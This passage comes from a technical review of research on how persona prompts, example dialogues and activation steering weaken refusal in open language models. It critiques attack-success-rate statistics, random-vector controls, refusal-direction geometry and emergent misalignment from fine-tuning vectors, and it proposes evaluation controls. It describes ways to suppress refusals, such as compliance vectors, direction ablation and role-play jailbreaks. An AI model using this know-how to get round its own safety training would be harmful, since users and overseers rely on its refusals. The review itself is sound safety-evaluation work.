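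The average ASR, however, rose sixfold between the weakest and strongest steering settings. At a quarter of the main strength, steering caused less harm than system prompts. The 61.8% average for Llama therefore applies to only one steering coefficient, and the claim that steering is the most dangerous route for Llama depends on that coefficient being a fair choice.

Li and colleagues defend the choice with a second control that matches personality strength. They gave Llama 50 everyday prompts, of the kind a developer might use to check a persona, and had another model (Qwen2.5-14B) rate each response on the Big Five from −2 to 2. They then looked for the coefficient that made the steered personalities about as strong as the prompted ones. Of the five coefficients, the one they had already used fitted best, with an average gap of 0.22 points over three personas.

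This comparison is better than those in many studies. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared steering a model during fine-tuning with steering the original model without fine-tuning, but could not match the two in strength. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%, and the steered original models never reached that range.

At the matched strength on Llama, the ASR of the conscientious and agreeable persona still rose from 3.8% when prompted to 81.8% when steered. The Dark Triad composite rose from 31.3% to 66.3%, and low conscientiousness fell from 41.4% to 29.5%. So generally stronger personalities under steering don't explain the reversal. However, the match was poorest for the conscientious and agreeable persona, which matters most here. Its gap was 0.41, compared with 0.12 for low conscientiousness and 0.13 for the composite.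 The team chose one coefficient for all three, and the published gaps don't show whether the steered version was too strong or too weak.

The ratings and the test of five strengths together are also evidence against the idea that the expressed personality causes the reversal. At a quarter of the main strength, the steered low-conscientiousness persona was 1.5 points away from the prompted version on a scale four points wide, so the personality was barely expressed. Yet the order was most clearly reversed at this setting and one other. The steering vectors may carry something besides the personality that affects refusal even at strengths too low for the personality to be noticeable.

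A third control tested why the example dialogues produced a low ASR on Llama. Examples might give the model a weaker personality than a system prompt does, or five harmless exchanges might make it more cautious whatever personality they show. Li and colleagues replaced the examples with neutral ones that had no personality, and the ASR was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% of the neutral persona without examples. They conclude that harmless examples have a mild safety effect of their own, so weaker personality does not fully explain the drop from 17.3% with system prompts to 5.9% with examples.

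This control has an unresolved flaw. The team tested the neutral examples separately for each of the 25 personas, with three runs each. If nothing about the persona remained in the prompt, all 25 should have given almost the same result. But the ASR was 9.1% for low conscientiousness and 0.6% for the conscientious and agreeable persona. Li and colleagues suggest that even neutral examples carry hints of personality, but that would explain the difference only if the examples varied between personas. A simpler explanation is that each persona's system prompt was still in place. In that case, neutral examples would have cut the ASR of low conscientiousness from 41.4% to 9.1%, a much larger effect than Li and colleagues claim.

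### How strong the statistical evidence is

Li and colleagues measure agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of personas and d is the difference between a persona's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

With system prompts, the rankings of personas by danger are similar for every pair of models, with ρ between 0.71 and 0.96. The highest correlation is between the two Qwen models, which share a family and probably much of their training; the other five pairs lie between 0.71 and 0.76. An evaluator with limited time could therefore reasonably apply a prompt ranking from one of these chat models to another. Low conscientiousness is the most dangerous single trait on Llama and Gemma, and second to low agreeableness on both Qwen models. Fitz and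 Romero (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, also found that lowering conscientiousness worsened results on safety-related tests, including those for truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). General knowledge scores fell too, so some of the loss may reflect poorer answers overall.

The reversal between prompting and steering has weaker support. Across the 24 personas on Llama, ρ is −0.37 with a p-value of 0.074, so unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. Pearson's r, which compares the ASR figures instead of their ranks, is −0.49 with a p-value of 0.015. On Gemma, ρ is slightly positive (0.24) and not statistically significant.

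The published r doesn't match the paper's results table. The table's 24 pairs of figures for Llama give an r of about −0.33 (p ≈ 0.12), although they reproduce the published ρ to within 0.01. The two values of r may come from different versions of the steering data, because the team removed some repeated runs before compiling the table.

The correlation also depends heavily on two personas, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, which are dangerous under prompting but have the lowest ASR under steering. Without them, r is close to zero and ρ is about −0.2. The remaining personas show no clear tendency to be safer under steering if they are more dangerous under prompting. Some, such as "anxious impulsive" (39.2% prompted and 73.8% steered), are dangerous under both methods.

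The test of five strengths has the same weakness, but more severely. Its five personas include the top two and the bottom two of the full steering ranking, which makes a strong negative correlation likely. Its p-values are also too low. The published 0.037 matches a standard formula that is accurate only for samples of more than 500, according to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. For small samples, the documentation suggests counting the possible orderings instead. Five personas can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten of these give a ρ of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9, so the exact p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. None of the five strengths gives a significant result by that count.

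A large effect for one persona can still be real without a correlation across all personas. The rise from 3.7% to 81.8% covers hundreds of requests and every domain, so chance can't plausibly explain it. There is strong evidence that prompt results failed to predict steering results for several personas on Llama, but much weaker evidence that steering reverses the whole ranking.

The appendix also reports that the steered personas rank similarly on Llama and Gemma, with ρ at about 0.70, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that the effects of steering are specific to each model. However, Gemma's ASRs under steering barely differ between personas, so a few answers determine their ranking. The ρ for steering is also only about 0.23 when calculated from the two models' results tables, although the same calculation for system prompts gives 0.70, as published. The tables therefore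 support the paper's conclusion better than its appendix does.

### Two models that reason before they answer

Li and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and so have a chance to identify harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is one of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. QwQ-32B is Alibaba's own reasoning model. They used ten of the personas and 20 requests per domain. For steering, they used a coefficient four times as large as for the chat models.

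| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 21.5% | 23.3% |
| Example dialogues | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| Both prompt routes | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| Steering, all ten personas | 22.4% | 9.3% |
| Steering, neutral persona only | 28.8% | 9.4% |

The paper concludes that reasoning reduces the risk from personas without removing it. Some risk clearly remains, but the claim that reasoning reduces it is harder to support, because the chat-model averages cover a different set of personas. For the same ten personas under system prompts, the chat models averaged 21.9% (Llama), 27.5% (Qwen3.5-9B), 28.5% (Gemma) and 32.2% (Qwen3.5-27B). The reasoning models did about as well as Llama, the best of the four. With example dialogues, both reasoning models did worse than Llama (6.3%) and Gemma (2.0%). The models also differ in much besides reasoning, so a fair test would compare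 one model with reasoning switched on and off.

Longer reasoning didn't obviously help either. DeepSeek's model wrote considerably more reasoning than QwQ but had a similar ASR under prompting. Li and colleagues counted phrases in the reasoning that matched patterns for recalling a safety policy or turning back from compliance, and found more of both in QwQ. They treat this as a lead for later work because no person checked the counts.

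The reversal appeared on DeepSeek's model. Under a system prompt, the conscientious and agreeable persona had an ASR of 6.3% and the low-conscientiousness persona had 21.5%. Under steering, their ASRs were 60.0% and 9.4%. Because the steering coefficient was so high, the team repeated the comparison at the chat models' setting, with 80 requests per persona from four of the domains. The conscientious and agreeable persona gave 41 unsafe answers and the low-conscientiousness persona gave 27, so the order under steering held, with a smaller gap. On QwQ, the steered personas had similar ASRs and showed no clear reversal.

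The neutral persona's 28.8% on DeepSeek's model is puzzling. Li and colleagues attribute it to the high coefficient, which they say raises the rate of unsafe answers for every personality. But a coefficient only scales a vector, and the neutral persona, with all five traits at medium, has no vector to scale. Li and colleagues don't specify what they added for it.

If steering for the neutral persona added some vector, the 28.8% ASR is evidence that strong steering makes this model less safe even without a personality. If it added nothing, 28.8% is the model's ordinary ASR on these requests. The second reading fits the Llama results better, because Llama's neutral persona had an ASR of 3.8% in the steering test, close to its 3.3% under a system prompt. Under that reading, the conscientious and agreeable persona would still have doubled the model's ASR, but the other eight steered personas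 averaged about 17%, so most of them would have made the model safer than it was without steering. Running the unsteered model on the same 160 requests would show which reading is right.

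## Steering without a persona: how much harm the intervention itself causes

Adding a trait vector to Llama-3.1-8B made the model less safe, and so did subtracting the same vector. In the 25-personality study by Li and colleagues, for example, the attack success rate was 81.0% for high openness and 40.7% for low openness, compared with 3.3% for the neutral persona. Since the two ends of a trait are opposites, some of the harm may come from disturbing the model's activations rather than from the personality the vector represents.

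Some simple arithmetic separates what the two ends of a trait share from what differs between them:

shared rise = (ASR high + ASR low) / 2 − baseline ASR

directional part = (ASR high − ASR low) / 2

For openness, the two ends average 60.9%, 57.6 points above the baseline, and each end lies about 20 points from that average. Li and colleagues also measured the cosine between each trait vector and Llama's refusal direction, and the last column of the table gives the averages.

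| Trait | Shared rise | Directional part | Cosine with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 57.6 | +20.2 | −0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 50.1 | +23.9 | −0.16 |
| Extraversion | 52.0 | −7.3 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 55.5 | +13.5 | −0.11 |
| Neuroticism | 32.3 | −26.9 | +0.08 |

The directional part closely tracks the cosine between the trait vector and the refusal direction (r is about −0.97, though over only five traits), as expected from the geometry. Extraversion is the exception, but its vector is almost at right angles to the refusal direction. The same geometry can't explain the shared rise, because reversing the vector also reverses the shift along the refusal direction. The shared rise is also larger, averaging 49 points against 18 for the directional part.

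The shared rise might come from the personalities themselves rather than from disturbance. Both ends of a trait are marked personalities, and any marked personality might draw the model away from its usual behaviour as a careful assistant. System prompts add no vector, so they allow a rough estimate of this effect. The same calculation on Llama's prompted personas gives an average shared rise of 11 points. If a marked personality has about the same effect under steering, some 38 of the 49 points remain unexplained.

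Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layers would test whether disturbing the model is enough to change the attack success rate (ASR). A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so over many draws the directional effects cancel and the average ASR measures the effect of disturbance alone. Li and colleagues report no such control, and their neutral persona can't replace it because it has no trait vector.

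### Random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested random vectors without any personas. They drew 1,000 vectors for each of two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and added each one while the model answered the 100 harmful requests in the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Across all vectors and requests, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%, up from about zero without steering. Llama3-8B's rate ranged from 6% for requests for expert advice to 27% for malware and hacking.

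These figures may be too high. Random steering still causes some harm in the revised 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, but less than in the first. The revised abstract gives a range of 1–13% across models, down from 2–27%. Llama3-8B's original 17% is above the new range.

Even 17% is well below the 52.8% that Llama-3.1-8B averaged for single-trait personas, which suggests that trait vectors do something random ones don't. But the comparison is loose, partly because the vectors differed so much in length. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors longer than the activations. Li and colleagues used vectors of length one, and the distances and cosines they published imply that Llama's activations had a length of roughly 9. (For two vectors of equal length n, the squared distance is 2n²(1 − cosine), and their baseline and neutral-prompt activations were 1.74 apart with a cosine of 0.983.) Each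 trait vector was therefore about a tenth as long as the activations, but the team added one at each of eight layers, so their combined length could reach 8.

The two teams also scored incoherent answers differently. Korznikov and colleagues told their judge to label them safe even if they mentioned something harmful, which lowers the ASR for random vectors. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard often labelled incoherent answers from the steered Dark Triad composite unsafe because they contained harmful fragments. This may raise the ASR for some personas, though the conscientious and agreeable persona's unsafe answers were coherent.

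Random vectors probably don't weaken refusal mainly by shifting activations along the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random vector twice as long as Llama's activations would therefore shift them along the refusal direction by only about 0.3, and half of all random vectors would shift them toward refusal. The conscientiousness vectors could add up to a shift of about 1.3, always away from refusal. Random steering may instead push activations into a region where the model's safety training works less reliably, but nobody has shown this directly.

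### Vectors for harmless purposes

Developers steer with vectors that have a useful effect, so it matters whether those vectors do more harm than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues took 1,000 vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 11% of the time when steered with them. In the first version of the paper, such features produced harmful answers 2–4 percentage points more often than random vectors under identical conditions, but that comparison used a single harmful request, and the revised abstract describes the two as comparable.

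Individual features varied widely in how often they caused harmful answers. One that represented "brand identity" caused them for 49 of the 100 requests, and 668 of the 1,000 features caused them for at least five. A feature that caused a harmful answer to one request usually did not for others, even within the same category. Short safety checks are therefore unreliable. If a vector causes harmful answers to five requests in a hundred, an evaluator who tries ten of the hundred at random has a 58% chance of seeing none.

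In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might well use. The first, built from 100 harmless instructions each paired with the openings of a refusal and a helpful reply, made models more compliant. The second made models answer in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. Both worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. For example, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

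Both vectors also raised the three models' average ASR on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public benchmark. ASR increased more when an automatic attacker rewrote each request in response to the model's answers, reaching nearly 99% in some cases. The attacker received only the model's text and could not control the steering.

The harm from the compliance vector is hardly a side effect. Xiong and colleagues obtained the vector by reversing one that separates refusing from complying, so it removes refusals by design, and nothing restricts it to harmless requests. The JSON vector is better evidence of a side effect because its contrasting texts differ only in a formatting instruction. Instead of using a fixed coefficient, the team moved each activation along the JSON direction only as far as the average for prompts that ask for JSON, so an oversized push along that direction can't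 explain the harm.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to the first few words of the answer. A refusal usually comes at the start, and a model that has begun a JSON object has already begun to answer. A written request for JSON could have a similar effect, in which case the cause would be the format, not the steering. The same doubt applies to personas, since a vector for thoroughness may make a model start a task before it has refused.

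### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well a steering vector's overlap with refusal predicts harm. Their vectors represented behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination, self-awareness and hostility to LGBTQ people, along with one Big Five trait, openness. They applied each vector at several strengths, both positive and negative, to Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-7b-it and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

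Steering usually changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests. With a simple jailbreak template added, changes often exceeded 30 points and ranged from a 50-point drop to a 57-point rise. In one case, the self-awareness vector raised Qwen2.5-14B's ASR from 4% to 42% on its own and to 80% with a jailbreak template.

A vector's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. The vector for hostility to LGBTQ people generally made models safer, while the one for openness generally made them less safe. Openness also had the highest ASR of any single trait in the 25-personality study, so two teams found the same tendency using vectors built from different texts and tested on different models.

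To relate the effects to geometry, Li, Fastowski and colleagues calculated a slope for each vector:

slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

With one jailbreak template, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in slopes in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The correlations in the other five are strong, although the published p-value for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors per model, and the team chose the template that gave the clearest effect. The relationship was steeper in larger models, which the team interprets as greater sensitivity. But the team's formula doesn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models could also explain the steeper relationship.

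The slope measures only the harm that depends on the vector's sign. A vector that raised ASR equally with both signs would have a slope of zero, however dangerous it was. The regression therefore explains why one end of a trait is worse than the other, as the cosines did for the Big Five on Llama-3.1-8B, but not why ASR rises with both signs.

Removing the overlap gives more direct evidence of cause. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal-aligned part of their vectors, the effect on ASR consistently shrank. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a related method that learns the harmful component of each vector instead of assuming that it matches the refusal direction. The harmful components for three behaviours overlapped on all three models tested, with cosines from 0.24 to 0.84. On Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers averaged these components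 and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not contributed to it. The rise in ASR from steering fell from 10.6 points to 4.7 and the vector still produced its intended behaviour, so more than half of its harm was unnecessary for that behaviour.

### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

Steering can also reproduce harm that a model learned in training. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the difference in their activations. They then added that average to the original model's activations.

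The steered model gave harmful answers more often in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, where the unsteered model gave almost none. Its overall rate of harmful answers was higher than the fine-tuned model's, and those answers contained less stray code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate. Cao and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both harmful and coherent, so garbled text doesn't inflate these results.

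Their benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, consist of harmful requests. A model that had merely stopped refusing would score badly on both, even if it had no wider tendency to do harm, so weakened refusal explains these results about as well as broad misalignment does. A vector of this kind also contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to bad advice. Comparing it with a vector from harmless fine-tuning, and with a random vector of equal length, would show how much of the effect depends on the bad examples.

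### What can be attributed to the persona

For Llama-3.1-8B, there is good evidence that a vector's direction matters. The ten single-trait vectors had the same length and were added at the same layers, yet ASR ranged from 8.7% for high neuroticism to 81.0% for high openness, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the spread. The high neuroticism result also shows that a vector of this size can do little harm overall, although its push toward refusal may be cancelling a larger general effect.

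Evidence that a steering vector's direction affects harm doesn't show that the personality trait is responsible. Overlap with refusal accounts for most of the difference between the two ends of a trait, and the sycophancy result suggests that this overlap could be incidental to the trait. If so, a conscientiousness vector without the refusal component would still make the model conscientious but do less harm.

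The shared rise of 49 points can't be attributed to any particular trait. Results with random vectors make it plausible that the disturbance from steering causes some of it, but the best available figures come from a different model, with different vector lengths and a different judge. For the conscientious and agreeable persona, the evidence therefore supports only the claim that its steering vectors, at the strength the team used, make Llama-3.1-8B answer most harmful requests. Results from system prompts are easier to attribute to a persona because no vector disturbs the model, though they still depend on the prompt's wording.

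These findings do not necessarily extend to other models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the ten single-trait personas averaged 4.4% under steering, against a baseline of 2.8%, so there was little shared increase. The trait vectors pointed toward or away from refusal as they did on Llama, but low conscientiousness was more dangerous than high (7.5% versus 3.5%), the opposite of what those directions predict.

### Controls for a steering test

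An evaluator who wants to blame or clear a persona needs several comparisons besides the steered persona itself:

1. The unsteered model, with the same requests, generation settings and judge.
2. At least 19 random vectors of the persona vector's length, added at the same layers. If the persona were no different from a random vector, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of scoring higher than all 19. Combined personas have longer vectors and need longer random ones.
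3. The persona vector with its sign reversed, to separate the shared rise from the directional part. The requests should include some that the unsteered model already answers, because an ASR near zero has no room to fall.
4. A vector for something harmless, such as a text format, built in the same way from the same number of examples.
5. The persona vector without its refusal component, v − (v · r)r, where r is the refusal direction at length one. For conscientiousness on Llama, this would leave about 99% of the vector's length. If ASR fell sharply while the model stayed as conscientious as before, the overlap would be responsible.
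6. Several strengths, expressed relative to the length of the activations at each layer. Matching the layer matters as much as matching the size. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026), switching off sparse-autoencoder features appeared more harmful than ordinary steering at equal disturbance, but less harmful once the researchers applied both at the same layer.
7. A separate label for garbled answers. Cao and colleagues saw harm rise with strength and then fall as the text degenerated, so a low ASR under strong steering may only mean that the model can no longer write.
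8. A test on each model that the vector produces the intended personality. Without one, a low ASR could mean that the steering did nothing.
9. Harmless requests and other kinds of behaviour. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark run on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, found that steering meant to change hallucination also moved the models' political views, by up to 21% to the right or 19% to the left depending on the model. An ASR would not have registered the change.

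## How a persona stops a refusal inside the model

An attack success rate can show that a steered model has stopped refusing, but not where in the model the refusal disappears. Zhong and Li looked for that location in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started from an earlier three-stage account of refusal. In that account, the model first detects that a request is harmful, then combines the evidence along the refusal direction, and in its late layers turns the result into words such as "I can't help with that".

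A persona could interfere with refusal at any stage. If it keeps the model from detecting harm, the model has no reason to refuse. If it interferes only in the late layers, the model computes a refusal but doesn't express it. A monitor that reads the middle layers would then still flag the request, even though the model answers it. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona they tested acts in the late layers.

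### Adding a compliant persona and taking it out again

To find the direction for the "compliant" persona, Zhong and Li wrote eight system prompts that tell the model to answer fully and directly, and eight that tell it to be evasive, withhold information or refuse. They combined each prompt with 15 questions and kept about 200 samples per side that showed the intended trait. They then took the difference between the two sides' average activations just before the model starts to answer.

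They then sent each model 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, first without steering and then with the compliance vector added at one late layer. In further runs they added the vector and also removed the persona component from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

The list of activations is h, and the persona direction, scaled to length one, is d. Removing the part of h that lies along d leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if d is (1, 0) and h is (5, 3), the result is (0, 3).

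| Refusal rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

On Llama, adding the persona reduced the number of refusals from 305 to 5, and then removing it at the same layer brought the number back to 303. This recovery is less informative than it looks because the removal comes immediately after the addition, before any other layer has used the result, so it mostly cancels the addition. It does show that Llama can refuse without the small amount of the persona component that it normally has.

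Removal two layers later is a better test because two layers have already processed the steered activations. Most refusals still came back. Zhong and Li also ran the random control at this later layer, so the fair comparison on Llama is 85.9% against 1.6% for the control. But a random direction contains almost none of the added vector, so removing it could hardly have restored refusals.

Zhong and Li take the pattern as evidence that personas control refusal in a narrow band of late layers. Removal failed two layers before the steered layer (1.9% on Llama) and worked only partly four layers after it. But there was nothing to remove at the earlier layer, because the vector had not yet entered the model. By the later layer, the layers in between may have passed the effect on to other directions. The band therefore begins where the researchers inserted the vector, and they would have to insert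 it at several other depths to find out whether late layers are special.

### "Computed but not expressed"

Steering doesn't change what the layers before the steered one compute while the model reads the request, so the design guarantees that any refusal signal they compute is still there. The experiment shows that this signal isn't enough to make the model refuse once something disturbs the late layers. A persona in a system prompt is different, because every layer processes its words and it could change how the model detects harm in the first place.

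In another test, Zhong and Li steered Llama toward compliance and also added the refusal direction. Llama refused 2.6% of requests when they added the refusal direction six layers before the persona, 42.8% when they added it two layers after the persona, and 65.5% when they added it at two late layers. They infer that the persona acts after the point where the model computes refusal.

The early addition may have failed because it made the answers incoherent. Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of them unsafe, yet a GPT-4o judge found almost no harmful information in them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a similar problem in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Amplifying a refusal direction taken from the residual stream made most answers to harmful requests repetitive, and the paper's judge counted the repetition as compliance. Zhong and Li also suspect that early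 addition causes a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removal test.

On Qwen, the late addition brought the refusal rate back to 69.6%, slightly above its level without steering. But the rate of harmful answers was 16.9%, compared with 5.1% without steering. The extra refusals had mostly replaced answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, so the model was still less safe than without steering, despite its normal refusal rate.

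The refusal rates also depend on wording, because Zhong and Li counted an answer as a refusal only if a listed phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near the start. Of Llama's answers under the compliant persona, 42.2% were harmful and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li call this last group "degenerate", but such answers can't all be gibberish, because 25.9% of the unsteered Qwen's answers were also classed this way and the steered models answered 50 harmless questions coherently. Some may be warnings or evasions without a listed phrase near the start.

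*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a set of features in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT changed first-person refusals into third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. This supports the idea that late layers control how a model words a refusal. Steering there could therefore lower a count of refusal keywords without making the model comply, although that can't explain the 42.2% of Llama's answers that were harmful.

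Written personas may interrupt refusal earlier. *HARC* (2026) measures harmfulness and refusal as separate directions, and reports that one well-known role-play jailbreak weakens the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. Both signals are strong again once the model has started answering, but that is too late to change the answer. In that case the model represents the harm but doesn't compute the refusal in time, so "computed but not expressed" doesn't describe the refusal correctly.

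Half of the source prompts for the compliant persona tell the model to withhold or refuse, so the persona's vector is close to a contrast between answering and refusing. Zhong and Li also made vectors for eight more ordinary traits, including patience and hostility, and found that steering with them changed the models' tone as intended. But they ran the safety tests only with the compliance vector. The test results help explain how a push toward answering defeats refusal, but they don't show whether a push toward conscientiousness works the same way.

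### Is the persona just refusal in reverse?

If the compliance vector were the refusal direction with its sign reversed, the result would be trivial, because steering would simply subtract refusal. The cosine between the two would then be −1. Zhong and Li measured −0.18 on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen at the steered layer, which is much closer to a right angle, and they conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the loss of refusals. (The vector was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with a model's default character.)

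A cosine of −0.18 means that only about 3% of the vector's squared length lies along the refusal direction; on Qwen it is about 8%. If the vector stopped refusals only by cancelling that direction, nearly everything else in it would be irrelevant. Comparing the models also suggests that cancellation is not the full explanation, since Qwen's vector opposes refusal more strongly but Qwen lost only about half its refusals, while Llama lost almost all of them.

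How far the vector pushes the model away from refusing depends on its length as well as its angle. To cancel the whole average gap between harmful and harmless requests, the vector would have to be 5.6 times as long as that gap on Llama (1 ÷ 0.18) and 3.6 times as long on Qwen. A shorter one would be enough for requests that the model only just refuses. Zhong and Li rescaled their vector to a reference length that they don't report, so readers can't check from the paper how much of the gap it cancelled. They acknowledge in an appendix that the vector has a component that opposes refusal, and Llama's cosine of −0.18 is more than ten times the size a random direction would typically give.

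Because the angle is close to 90 degrees, cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still be a substantial part of it. Removing the refusal component from the compliance vector before steering would test this directly, but the study's eleven conditions did not include it.

### The same angle as an explanation

Li and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from nearly the same number. They partly attribute the danger of steered conscientious personas on Llama-3.1-8B to an average cosine of −0.164 between the persona and refusal directions.

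| High end of the trait | Cosine with refusal | ASR when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% |

The three traits that point most strongly away from refusal have the highest attack success rates (ASR), and the only trait that points toward refusal has the lowest. Among the top three, however, openness has the highest ASR but points away from refusal the least.

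Five data points can't support a much stronger claim than that. The rank correlation between opposition and ASR is 0.7, with an exact p-value of about 0.23. With so few points, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would pass the usual 5% cutoff. Pearson's r is stronger, at −0.94, but much of that comes from neuroticism. Without that trait, r is −0.79 over four points.

The five traits aren't independent cases. The vectors for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness have cosines of 0.41 to 0.44 with one another, so they would tend to have similar effects whatever the cause. The data are consistent with the claim that a vector's opposition to refusal adds to the danger on this model, but they can't establish a threshold below which a vector is safe or rank two vectors with similar cosines with refusal.

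The direct shift away from refusal is also probably too small to explain the unsafe answers by itself. For extraversion, the cosines over the eight steered layers add up to a push of only about 0.5. The length of the refusal direction before scaling, which is normally the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, grew from 2.5 to 7.7 over the measured layers. The direct push therefore covers at most a fifth of the gap, yet the steered model gave unsafe answers to 48.0% of requests. Later layers could amplify the push, but the rise in attack success rate at both ends of each trait also suggests that something else contributes.

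The pattern doesn't hold for Qwen3.5-9B, where the cosines have the same signs but steering along single traits did little harm. Li and colleagues therefore describe the account as specific to Llama and suggest using the cosine to screen vectors on a given model.

### Prompting and steering leave the model in different states

Both accounts concern vectors that researchers inject. Li and colleagues tested whether a written personality produces similar activations by comparing the two methods on Llama. They used three personas (low conscientiousness, high agreeableness and high neuroticism), with 20 requests each. The ranges below cover all three.

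| Routes compared | Average cosine over layers | Cosine at the least similar layer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and example dialogues | 0.83–0.92 | 0.74–0.90 |
| System prompt and steering | 0.51–0.54 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Example dialogues and steering | 0.49–0.53 | 0.11–0.17 |

The two kinds of prompt produce similar internal states in the model, but steering toward the same personality produces a different one. The difference is greatest at layers 21 to 23 of 32, where the activations are little more similar than two unrelated vectors might be. This fits the finding that a personality's safety under prompting did not predict its safety under steering.

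The figures probably exaggerate the difference. Li and colleagues report using four times the main steering strength for some of their internal analyses, including comparisons between routes. Greater strength alone can lower the cosine between the activation before and after steering. For example, if an activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 7.5 at a right angle to it, the cosine is 0.8. With a vector four times as long, it is about 0.32. A comparison at the strength used in the safety tests would be more useful.

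A low cosine between the system prompt and steering routes does not indicate danger either. The cosine fell to about 0.13 for both high agreeableness and high neuroticism, but their attack success rates under steering were 72.3% and 8.7%, respectively. A low cosine can indicate that a prompt test and a steering test examine different states of the model, but it does not show which state is less safe.

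### Refusal in other kinds of model

Llama and Qwen are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to carry information between tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether the refusal direction exists in models that work differently. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which updates a running summary with each token. RWKV-6 also uses a recurrent update, and Zamba2-7B combines attention with a state-space design.

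The team fitted a rotation that aligns Llama's activations with those of each target model, used it to map Llama's refusal direction into that model, and removed the direction there. On Falcon-Mamba, this raised ASR from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction gave 9.0%. On RWKV-6, ASR rose from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it to 32.3%. On Zamba2, removal raised ASR from 8.9% to 93.3% at the output of the state-space component, but only to 16.7% at the output of attention. A refusal direction therefore seems to exist outside transformers too, although much of the increase on RWKV-6 came from disturbing the model rather than from removing that particular direction.

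The evidence on personas fits either account less well. Bosco and Srinivasan measured the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to a harmful request. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.30 on Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 on RWKV-6. On the two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it was +0.65 and +0.74 in the residual stream, but close to zero at the attention output, before that output is added to the stream.

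Despite the positive cosine, Mistral gave unsafe answers to 63.5% of role-play requests in one test and 86.0% in another, compared with 26.5% of plain harmful requests. Amplifying refusal at the attention output raised the 63.5% rate to 78.0%. Perhaps the role-play text resembles an attack and so activates the refusal direction, while other effects of the persona still lead the model to answer.

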